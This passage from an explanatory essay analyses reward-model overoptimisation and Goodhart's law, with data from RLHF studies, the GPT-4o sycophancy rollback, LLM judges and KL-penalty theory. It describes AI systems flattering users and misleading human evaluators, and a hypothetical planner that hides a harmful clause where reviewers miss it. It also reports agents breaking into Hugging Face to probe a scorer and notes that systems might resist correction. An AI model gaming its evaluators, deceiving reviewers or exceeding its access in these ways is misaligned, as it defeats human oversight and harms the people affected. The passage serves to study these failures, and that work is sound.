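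These figures need a large caveat. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that neither reward model for the question task received the passage. The model being trained received a version cut so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions had become unanswerable. It could not learn to answer correctly, and its reward would not have indicated when an answer was correct. About 30 per cent of the programming problems had also lost part of their description. The original study's first author told the critics that the reward model lacked the passage because human judges in earlier work had not had all of it either.

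Chandna and colleagues re-ran the Chatbot Arena setting with a newer model, the full passages and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas it had stayed near 50 in the original. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, the model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as reward rose, as it had before. They re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human part of the study. They do not dispute that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people.

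The table is therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, but better evidence of what happens when the reward comes from a judge without the relevant facts. Evaluators of ambitious plans will often lack relevant facts too. A board without the other hospital's records is like a reward model that never saw the passage. The human evaluators did have the passage, and they still accepted more wrong answers after the training than before.

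### Approval from users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy of a GPT-4o update partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), published a few days earlier, had attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not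 publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version because of the users' reactions, and later said that decision was wrong.

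Both the new training signal and the user trial measured whether people liked the answers. If users tend to like flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will score well in the trial, however many users take part. The testers who felt uneasy were asking a different question, and their unease turned out to be the useful warning. OpenAI later said that such concerns could block a release even when the metrics looked good, and it began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process.

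Better raters would help with some errors, but the quality of a case also depends on who presents it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with either an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for them. In the fourth, people could donate part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence relative to a neutral conversation, compared with 6.6 pence for professional fundraisers.

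The people being persuaded were poor at noticing false statements. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether they felt the persuader had lied or made things up. The effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points when Hackenburg and colleagues asked again five to ten months later.

None of these people were checking a plan, and many of the questions had no correct answer. The researchers had also instructed the AI to persuade, which the developers of a planner would have no reason to do. Still, a rater usually judges a plan within minutes of reading the case for it, when a persuasive presentation has its strongest effect. Asking the board to vote again after some months might remove part of that effect, but a reward model trained on the first votes would keep it.

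### Judges that reason before they score

Many developers now use language models as judges in place of some or all of the raters. Older reward models read an answer and output a number, while a reasoning judge writes out an assessment before giving a verdict.

In *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a judge that writes a list of checks based on the user's request before looking at any answer. It then applies the checks to two competing answers and names the better one. The training used no human comparisons. For ordinary requests, the researchers had a model answer both the request and a distorted version of it, then labelled the answer to the distorted version as worse. For mathematics, they labelled answers by whether the final result was correct. The judge then assessed these pairs and learned from both the assessments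 that led to the right verdict and those that did not.

It scored 93.9 on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, and did better than judges trained on up to 30 times as much data. It doesn't get tired and has no three-minute limit. The researchers trained it with each pair in both orders so that it would not favour whichever answer came first. But its labels contain assumptions. In the mathematics pairs, for example, a solution that reached the right result by faulty steps counted as good.

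Writing out the reasoning may matter less as models improve. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compared small models of three sizes as judges, with and without reasoning. It found that the larger models had less room to improve because, even without reasoning, they already judged better than the smaller ones.

Some developers give the judge a rubric, a written list of what a good answer must contain. In health care, for example, judges score answers against criteria written by medical experts. A rubric can greatly reduce errors of attention. Suppose the hospital's rubric includes the question "What happens to patients whom the plan sends elsewhere?" and 95 raters in 100 now notice the clause, up from 25. If the raters otherwise choose as they did, Plan A's share of the vote falls from 70 to 14 per cent, and the fitted difference falls from 0.85 to −1.8. Adding 10,000 raters without the rubric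 would not have produced this change.

A rubric contains only what its author thought to include, so it brings both the author's knowledge and the author's ignorance to every judgement. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that a judge with a rubric agreed with human raters on 97.5 per cent of 2,830 pairs and contradicted them on nine. But those pairs were easy to judge. On a scale from 0 to 1, the raters gave the better answers an average of 0.97 and the worse ones 0.12. A plan with a fault on page 212 would be harder to judge.

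### When AI preferences replace human ones

Developers can also use a judge model's verdicts as training data in place of human raters' choices, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The mathematics is the same as for human comparisons, so a shared mistake has the same effect whether people or models make it. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that the scores then inherit the judge model's blind spots and linguistic biases.

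AI judges err differently from people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach, lists their known faults, including favouring answers in a certain position and text they wrote themselves. It also cites an early finding that strong judges agreed with human preferences on general chat more than 80 per cent of the time.

An AI judge can agree with people much less on material it was not developed for. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by models that reason before writing with stories by models that do not. People preferred the reasoning models' stories in 58 per cent of their votes. Five versions of an AI judge preferred those stories in 87 to 99 per cent of the comparisons where the judge expressed a preference, and agreed with people only 64.9 per cent of the time on average. The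 judge had earlier agreed well with people on the material it was developed for.

The Bradley–Terry formula converts those percentages into the score gaps a reward model would learn if a developer trained it on them. The human votes give the reasoning models' stories a lead of about 0.3 points, while the AI judges' votes give them a lead of between 1.9 and 4.4. Human readers disagree about stories, which would normally keep the fitted scores close together. The AI judges agree with each other, so training on their votes would turn a mild human preference into an overwhelming one.

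Agreement among AI judges is easy to mistake for accuracy. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, had three AI judges and three human annotators rate how comprehensive some legal analyses were. The AI judges' agreement with each other was 0.41, against 0.09 for the annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Yet each AI judge's scores correlated only weakly with the human consensus, between 0.16 and 0.33. Part of that weakness must come from the annotators, who agreed too little to provide a reliable standard. The AI judges and the annotators still ranked the three set-ups being tested in the same order.

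A majority vote among several judges can cancel out their individual quirks but not the errors they share, as with the 10,000 raters who all overlook page 212. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which studies advertising in chatbot answers, used eight judges and found that adding judges did not necessarily add independent measurements. Their majority vote predicted human preferences less well than one small model trained on human choices.

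Early evidence suggests that AI judges may also do worse on AI-written work, which is most of what they would have to assess. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, an AI judge's marks correlated with human marks at 0.76 for 30 solutions written by people and at 0.64 for 15 written by language models. The human graders agreed with one another about equally well on both kinds. With so few solutions, the difference could be due to chance.

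For the hospital, an AI judge with a good rubric would probably be a better rater than most people. It would read all of page 212, check the sums, and review the last plan of the day as carefully as the first. It would catch the clause if its rubric or its own knowledge led it to ask about transferred patients. It would still miss a harm that neither the board nor its training had given it any reason to look for, and it might also favor a certain style of writing. Neither the board nor the judge would have access to facts that only the planning system has.

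Another limitation of most accuracy figures for judges is that they measure agreement with people. When people share a mistake, a judge that makes the same mistake scores higher than one that doesn't. Mathematics and programming partly avoid this problem because their labels can come from a known result, but a hospital plan has no such labels until its effects on patients are known. A judge that scores 93.9 on RewardBench still misjudges about six pairs in a hundred. The score doesn't show whether those errors are unrelated or share a cause. If they share a cause, a search for highly rated plans could exploit it repeatedly.

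## What happens when plans are chosen for their high scores?

A plan can score highly because it is good or because the evaluator has overrated it. A search that keeps the highest-scoring of many plans favours both kinds. The chosen plan therefore tends to be overrated, even if the evaluator is right on average and has no blind spots.

### The optimiser's curse

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimiser's curse* in 2006. To see how large it can be, suppose the system drafts 1,000 plans for the hospital. Their true values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each plan's score is its true value plus an error drawn from the same distribution, independently of the true values.

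The scores then have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the top score averages about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. True value and error have the same variance, so each contributes half of the top score on average. The board therefore picks a plan that scores about 4.6 but is worth about 2.3 on average. It has still done well, since a plan picked at random is worth 0 on average.

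When the evaluator is less reliable, the winning plan has a higher score but a lower true value. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2, the top score averages about 7.2, of which only about 1.4 is true value.

A board that knows how reliable its scores are can correct for this. With normal distributions centred on zero, Bayes' rule gives the expected true value of a plan that scores *s*:

expected true value = *s* × Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error))

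In the first case, the board should halve every score. This lowers its expectations but doesn't change which plan ranks first, because the ranking changes only if some scores are more reliable than others. A plan that scores 5 with an error standard deviation of 2 has an expected true value of 1, while a plan that scores 4 with an error standard deviation of 1 has an expected true value of 2, so the board should choose the plan with the lower score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, describes this as the easiest version of the problem to solve, because Bayes' rule handles it.

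### When a few errors are enormous

Normally distributed errors are hardly ever huge, but other kinds of error sometimes are. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, and a single extreme case can then outweigh everything else. Suppose that true values still follow the standard normal distribution, but the chance of an error larger than *x* is 1/*x*² for any *x* above 1, with overrating and underrating equally likely. One plan in 100 then has an error larger than 10, and one in 10,000 has an error larger than 100.

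| Drafts compared | Winner's score, normal errors | Winner's true value, normal errors | Winner's score, heavy-tailed errors | Winner's true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | about 40 | about 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | about 125 | about 0.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | about 1,250 | about 0.004 |

A longer search keeps finding better plans if the errors in their scores are normally distributed, but if the errors are heavy-tailed, it finds a plan that is no better than one picked at random. The winning score is then almost all error, because a plan needs an enormous error to reach the top and being two points better than its rivals hardly helps.

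If the board knew that its errors had this shape, it would treat a score of 40 as a warning. Under these assumptions, a plan's expected true value is about 1 if it scores 3 and below 0.1 if it scores 40. But the board has hardly any cases from which to learn the shape of its errors far out in the tail.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of heavy optimisation depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between goal and measure. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which increasing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. The table shows the weak form.

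Errors with ordinary tails can also cause harm if they are correlated with true value. The hospital's transfer clause raises the recorded survival rate by moving dying patients elsewhere, so the same clause causes both the overrating and the harm. Suppose the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2 and have a correlation of −0.6 with true value. The best-scoring of 1,000 plans then scores about 5.2 but is worth about −0.4, which is worse than a random plan. Assuming that errors are independent of true value simplifies the mathematics, but *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) classifies these outcomes without that assumption.

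### Four versions of Goodhart's law

These effects are instances of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind it, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the optimiser's curse. The measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so choosing plans that score high on the measure partly selects for the difference between the two. If 1,000 staffing plans are compared, part of the largest forecast gain is probably due to chance error in the forecast.

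In *extremal* Goodhart, the relationship between measure and goal changes at the extremes. Perhaps hospitals that discharge patients a day earlier have better results because fewer patients catch infections. A search that rewards short stays could choose a plan that sends people home within hours of major surgery, which none of those hospitals tried. *Embedded Agency* likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolating between known points and extrapolating beyond them, and notes that the change can be sharp and therefore hard to anticipate.

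*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the measure and the goal are correlated but neither causes the other. Well-managed hospitals may keep thorough records and also lose fewer patients. A reward model that has learned this correlation would give a high score to a plan that doubles record-keeping, even though the patients would be no better off.

The *adversarial* kind requires someone or something to exploit the measure on purpose. A planning system that had worked out that board members stop reading after 50 pages could put the transfer clause on page 212 so that they would miss it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to have been trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

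The right remedy depends on the kind of Goodhart effect. Shrinking the scores corrects for regressional Goodhart, and an experiment that changes only the paperwork would expose causal Goodhart. Neither would stop a planner that adapts to whatever the board does next.

### Measuring how hard a search has pushed

Counting drafts measures the pressure from a simple search. Training a policy leaves no pile of drafts to count, so researchers compare what the policy produces before and after training. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If *Q* is the distribution of outputs before training and *P* the distribution afterwards, then

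D<sub>KL</sub>(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) ln(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs *x*. The result is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the policy comes to favour outputs that used to be rare. Suppose a policy at first proposes transferring patients in 1 plan out of 100, and after training does so in half of its plans, with no other change. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99), or about 1.6. The unit is the *nat*, because the formula uses natural logarithms.

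For *best-of-n sampling*, in which the system drafts *n* plans and submits the one with the highest score, the divergence has an exact value if no two plans tie:

D<sub>KL</sub> = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

The formula follows from ranking all possible plans by score. Let *u* be the fraction of plans that a given plan beats. Picking the best of *n* drafts makes that plan *n* × *u*<sup>*n*−1</sup> times as likely to be chosen as it would be with a single draft, and averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winning plans gives the formula. The result is 0.19 nats for the best of two drafts, 5.9 for the best of 1,000, and only 12.8 for the best of a million. When *n* is large, each doubling of *n* adds about 0.7.

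Developers also use the divergence to restrain training. Instead of maximising the score alone, they choose the policy π that maximises

average score − λ × D<sub>KL</sub>(π ‖ π<sub>0</sub>),

where π<sub>0</sub> is the policy they started with and λ sets the price of moving away from it. The idea is to keep the policy close to outputs on which the reward model is reasonably accurate. The best solution multiplies each output's original probability by exp(score/λ) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. At λ = 1, a plan that scores three points more than another becomes about 20 times as likely relative to it, and at λ = 0.5, about 400 times.

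In the example with normal errors, this policy's average true value equals the square root of its KL divergence. A divergence of 5.9 nats gives an average true value of 2.4, close to the 2.3 from the best of 1,000 drafts. Each additional nat adds less true value, but never reduces it. With real reward models, however, researchers found that the curves bent downwards.

### The overoptimisation curves

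Measuring that bend takes more trustworthy judgements than anyone could afford to buy from people, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of human judges. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

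The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted one curve for each method of optimisation:

- best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

Here α measures how fast the gold score improves at first and β how strongly it later declines, and both vary between reward models. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula from experiments with up to 1,000 drafts, and it then predicted the gold score with up to 60,000, which is better evidence for the formula than fitting it to those results afterward.

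If the best-of-*n* curve has α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.25 after about 1,400 drafts and is still about 1.0 after a million. Generating hundreds of times too many drafts therefore loses about a fifth of the gain, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of drafts. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, Gao and colleagues found that the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

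With larger proxy models, the gold score peaked higher and declined less, and the changes were smooth enough to predict. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. If that held generally, a more capable planner would not exploit its evaluator any faster. But the comparison covers only two sizes of a model that is now very old, and neither was close to being able to study its evaluator.

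Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall in α to regressional Goodhart effects and most of the decline, β, to extremal ones. Normally distributed errors that are independent of the gold score cannot explain the decline, because with such errors the gold score always rises with the proxy. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects from models as weak as the ones they studied, and they warned that their curves might break down once models could manipulate the proxy.

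Part of the finding carries over to methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to results from such methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. The curve fitted well, with half the error of a simple quadratic. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

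The experiment's main limitation is that it treats the gold model's preferences as correct by definition, so the gold model cannot make mistakes such as overlooking page 212. The experiment therefore measures how far a proxy departs from its labels when it is optimised against, but not how far the labels depart from what people want. Gao and colleagues name this second source of overoptimisation as the main thing their set-up does not capture. The proxies and the gold model also had the same architecture, which may make them agree more than a reward model and a hospital board would. For real evaluators, the total error is probably larger than these curves show, though how much larger is unknown.

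### How much pressure a given amount of data can bear

If more comparisons allow a harder search, a developer would like to know the rate of exchange. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one for an idealised case. True values are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, a policy may move at most *K* nats from its starting point, and it learns about the plans only from *M* comparisons. They prove that no method, however clever, can gain more on average than about

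σ × √(2 × min(*K*, ln *M*)),

leaving out a factor for how far comparisons made for one request help with another. The first limit comes from the budget: a policy that stays close to its starting point cannot concentrate on the best plans. The second comes from the data, because a plan that appears in no comparison looks average, and *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* plans. The best budget therefore grows like ln *M*. A smaller one wastes information, while a larger one spends its extra pressure on errors.

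Doubling the number of comparisons raises ln *M* by about 0.7, and doubling the number of drafts raises the divergence by about the same amount. In this idealised case, a board that wants to choose among twice as many drafts therefore needs about twice as many comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40 per cent.

The experiments again used a model as the gold standard, this time one with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. Aouad and colleagues varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy could reach with up to 8,192 drafts. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln *M* explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in those peaks. Plain ln *M* explained 99.0 per cent, so the results for that proxy barely distinguish the two, but the square root fitted better for the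 larger proxies. Growth proportional to *M* explained only 57 per cent. The pattern held slightly less closely when random noise changed a third of the labels. The experiments did not test mistakes that all the raters share.

### What a KL penalty can and cannot guarantee

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the score as true value plus error and examines what a KL penalty guarantees. Whether a low KL divergence means that little has changed depends on the tails of the error distribution.

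If the scores under the starting policy have a heavy tail and a finite average, the penalty guarantees nothing. For any target average score, however high, and any limit on divergence above zero, however small, some policy meets both. Such a policy acts normally almost all the time and very rarely produces a plan with an extremely high score. In the heavy-tailed example above, suppose a policy acts as before in 999 cases out of 1,000 and otherwise produces a plan with an error above 10,000. Its average score rises by about 20, but its divergence is only about 0.01 nats, a small fraction of the divergence from picking the better of two drafts. If the errors have a heavy tail and true value has a light one, the average score can rise without limit as the divergence shrinks towards zero, while average true value does not improve. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

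With light tails, a small divergence allows only a small rise in the average score. Kwa and colleagues also prove that relaxing the penalty can raise the true value of the best policy under it as high as you like. This holds if error and true value are independent, both have light tails, true value has no upper limit and the scores vary continuously. Error still accounts for part of the high score, as in the optimiser's curse, but not all of it.

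The same contrast appears without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues also consider an evaluator that sets a pass mark and picks at random from the plans that score above it. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true values, the average quality of accepted plans returns to that of unselected plans as the pass mark rises. If the errors' tail is light enough, raising the pass mark improves the average without limit. Both results again assume that error and true value are independent.

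Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of answers written by a chatbot looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched directly for text that would get extreme scores, and found nothing that a policy could easily exploit. Producing the best text they found one time in a hundred would have taken about 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring, but only for those two models and that search. Light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, and both models are tiny by present standards.

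Even the bad case shows only that certain policies exist. Training may never find them, and Kwa and colleagues think score and divergence are more likely to grow together. A developer can also rule out catastrophic Goodhart by using a reward with an upper limit. The weakest point of the good case is its assumption of independence, which Kwa and colleagues say seems to fail in practice. The transfer clause is an example of how it fails. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

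### Knowing when to stop

If true value rises and then falls, the obvious remedy is to stop optimising at the peak. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied when this is possible, using simulated worlds small enough to compute everything exactly. These included grids that an agent walks across and networks of up to 512 randomly connected states. For each world they drew a true reward at random and blended it with another random reward to make proxies that differed from the true reward by varying amounts. They then optimised each proxy increasingly hard. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell.

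Their explanation is geometric. A policy's reward depends on how often it takes each action in each situation, and these frequencies can be represented as a point inside a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in that space. Optimisation moves the point in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then along the surface. Moving along the surface still increases the proxy reward, but it may reduce the true reward.

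This picture also gives a stopping rule. If the true direction lies within 30 degrees of the proxy, then a step that stays within 60 degrees of the proxy cannot lower the true reward, because the two angles add up to at most 90 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues prove that an optimiser avoids the decline if it stops before it has to turn further than this. Because the rule must guard against every true reward within the allowed angle, it may stop the optimiser while the actual true reward is still rising. The rule also needs a reliable limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, so a hospital board would have to know how wrong its scores could be before it could use the rule.

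*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses that difficulty to argue for restricting the optimisation of general-purpose AI. The argument starts from two gaps. Developers cannot write down exactly what they want, and training never quite produces a model that satisfies what they did write down, because models have limited capacity, data are finite and training stops short of the best solution. Without a mathematical description of these gaps, nobody can tell whether they are harmless or would make strong optimisation work against its purpose. Since nobody can know in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm, Maier and colleagues argue for a limit set on principle, before the damage appears. They add that autonomous systems might resist correction, which could make the damage permanent.

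The first half of this seems right, but the inference to a limit is less secure. Not knowing where the breaking point lies is a reason for caution, but a limit set without that knowledge may be far too strict or far too loose. The claim that nobody can locate the point in advance also needs qualifying. Gao and colleagues predicted the course of the gold score from smaller experiments, which they could do because they had the gold score. The disagreement therefore depends on whether developers have an independent measure of true value that is accurate enough to show when that value starts to fall.

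*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026), a workshop paper on legal reasoning, shows how easily such a measure can miss a fall in performance. Sahoo and Shenk trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer yes-or-no legal questions, but rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length, with a small KL penalty. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while accuracy fell from 50 per cent to 7.2 per cent and the share of replies containing a properly formatted answer fell from 90 per cent to 10.9 per cent. They also logged a true reward, which counted +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. It stayed near zero throughout, because a model that guesses and a model that never answers both score about zero.

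The case is extreme by design, since the proxy did not measure correctness. Part of the collapse may also come from the length limit. Replies were limited to 256 tokens (the word fragments that language models produce), but the reward favoured longer ones. The answer was supposed to come last, so long replies were cut off before reaching it. Sahoo and Shenk say they cannot separate this effect from a learned preference for not answering. When the model did answer, it was right 65.7 per cent of the time, but it answered in only about 35 cases.

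### Is overoptimisation a mild and manageable problem?

A developer could find this evidence fairly reassuring. In four out of five of the simulated experiments, the true reward never fell. The best-of-*n* curve declines gently, the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined had light tails, and larger reward models are harder to overoptimise. When OpenAI's update to GPT-4o flattered users, the company began withdrawing it within days. On this view, overoptimisation is a familiar fault that developers can avoid by checking for it and stopping the optimisation in time.

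Much of this is correct for the products that developers train today. If an overoptimised chatbot gives many slightly worse answers, people notice, and the next version is better. But knowing when to stop optimising requires someone who can judge the results. An expert with an hour to spare may be able to judge a chatbot answer. The board would learn the hospital plan's true value from patients' deaths over the following years, and it has only one hospital in which to test plans. It could guess when to stop, for example by having the system draft 20 plans (2.0 nats) instead of 10,000 (8.2 nats). Under the normal-error assumptions, that lowers the winner's true value from 2.7 to about 1.3, which is a real loss if the errors turn out to be harmless. Quantilisers limit optimisation within the search itself by picking at random from a top fraction of plans.

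KL divergence is also an unreliable measure of optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more of it than best-of-*n* does for the same improvement, and they point out that a small, well-aimed change could alter a policy's behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence. A limit that was safe for one search method may be unsafe for another, and a planner that knows more about its evaluator would presumably be better at finding such changes.

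The other standard remedy is to refresh the reward model: optimise for a while, have people compare the new outputs, retrain the reward model on their answers and continue. Gao and colleagues estimated what this could achieve. Suppose the developer splits a total distance *d* into *k* equal stages with a fresh reward model for each. If α and β stay the same from stage to stage and the distances simply add up, the final gold score is

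*d*(α − β ln *d* + β ln *k*).

Refreshing thus adds β*d* ln *k*. Taken literally, the formula implies that refreshing multiplies the highest attainable score by *k*, even when *k* is 100. This is implausible, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the stages become very short. In the formula, refreshing also does not reduce the losses already included in α, such as those from the optimiser's curse.

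Even so, refreshing addresses a real weakness. As the search moves away from familiar plans, the reward model has to extrapolate, and new comparisons of the unfamiliar plans help it predict the raters better. But if the raters miss the transfer clause, every refresh trains the reward model to repeat the error, and the plans that survive many rounds are the ones whose faults the raters never see. Wang and colleagues describe a similar process in which policy and evaluator adapt to each other and develop shared blind spots.

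Neither remedy can recover information that has already been lost from the score. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) asks whether a developer should build the user's preferences into training or train a model to predict facts and apply the preferences afterwards. His example has a low-risk case, a high-risk case and a decision threshold between them. A model trained only to predict accurately gives the two cases different scores. If training instead puts extra weight on the worse mistake and uses the usual controls that keep models simple, the model's outputs move towards the middle, and both cases may get nearly the same score. No choice of threshold can then separate them.

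Suppose half the plans before a hospital board have a 5 per cent chance of doing serious harm and half have a 40 per cent chance, and accepting a harmful plan is four times as bad as rejecting a harmless one. The board should reject any plan whose chance of harm exceeds 20 per cent. Counting each wrongful rejection as a loss of 1, the average loss per plan is 0.40 if the board can tell the two groups apart. If it gives every plan the same blended estimate of 22.5 per cent, it rejects them all and the average loss rises to about 0.78.

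This favours asking a model for separate predictions, such as how many transferred patients would die, over one overall rating. Gans assumes that building preferences into a model makes its learning less worthwhile at the margin, which he says developers have to check for some common ways of weighting mistakes. He also assumes that users apply the right threshold themselves, but busy people may do better with a model that applies it for them. A search can also exploit errors in separate predictions, but the board can compare the predicted number of deaths among transferred patients with the actual number, which it can't do with a rating of 4.6.

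## Can a value model be trusted on plans unlike its training data?

The board can compare predicted deaths with actual deaths only for plans that somebody has tried. But the main reason to want a better planner is that it proposes plans nobody has tried. If the hospital's system suggested a small change to last winter's rota, the board could judge it from experience but would gain little. The board might gain much more from a plan that reorganised every ward around a new way of treating infections, but nobody has rated anything like it.

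A *distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is now used on. A reward model predicts how people would rate a plan, which helps little when people don't know what the plan would do. The board would prefer a *value model*, which is meant to track a plan's true value even where human ratings are missing or wrong.

In points 10 to 12 of his list for MIRI, Yudkowsky gives three reasons why the shift will be large for systems that could do something decisive. Developers cannot train a system by letting it make lethal mistakes and marking them as bad, so they have to train it in safer conditions. They also cannot make a million failed attempts at a huge project, so they have to train it on smaller tasks. And a more intelligent system has options that a less intelligent one never considers. The hospital faces mild versions of all three problems.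 It can't collect ratings by harming patients, a full trial takes years, and the next version of the planning system will draft plans that this one would not.

### How a small average error can allow a large loss

The simplest measure of how much accuracy a model loses on new cases is the *generalisation gap*. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the model's average error on the new cases minus its average error on the old ones. If a value model's predictions of yearly deaths are off by 2 on average for familiar plans and by 9 for unfamiliar ones, the gap is 7. Calculating it requires knowing how the unfamiliar plans turned out.

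An average error can hide the errors that matter most, because a search does not choose plans at random. Suppose a value model predicts the number of lives saved perfectly, except for one rare kind of plan that it overrates by 50 lives. If that kind makes up one in 10,000 of the training cases, the average error is only 0.005 lives, and the model would do very well on any test drawn from the same cases. But a search that can readily produce the rare kind of plan will tend to choose it. The *regret*, which is the true value lost when the board carries out the model's top-ranked plan instead of the best plan available, can then be as high as 50 lives.

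A low average error does limit the regret if the training data cover every plan that the search could choose. Let *q* be the smallest probability that the training distribution gives to any of these plans, and ε the average size of the model's errors. Because the model scores the chosen plan at least as high as the best one, the regret cannot exceed the sum of its errors on those two plans. Each of those errors counts towards the average with a weight of at least *q*, so

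regret ≤ ε/*q*.

With 100 equally common plans and an average error of 0.1 lives, the regret is at most 10 lives. With 10,000 such plans and the same average error, the limit is 1,000 lives, which is every patient the hospital admits in a year. If the search can choose a plan that never occurs in training, *q* is zero and the formula guarantees nothing, however small the training error. A better planner is worth having because it can find such plans. This is a worst case, and a value model may well be right about a new plan.

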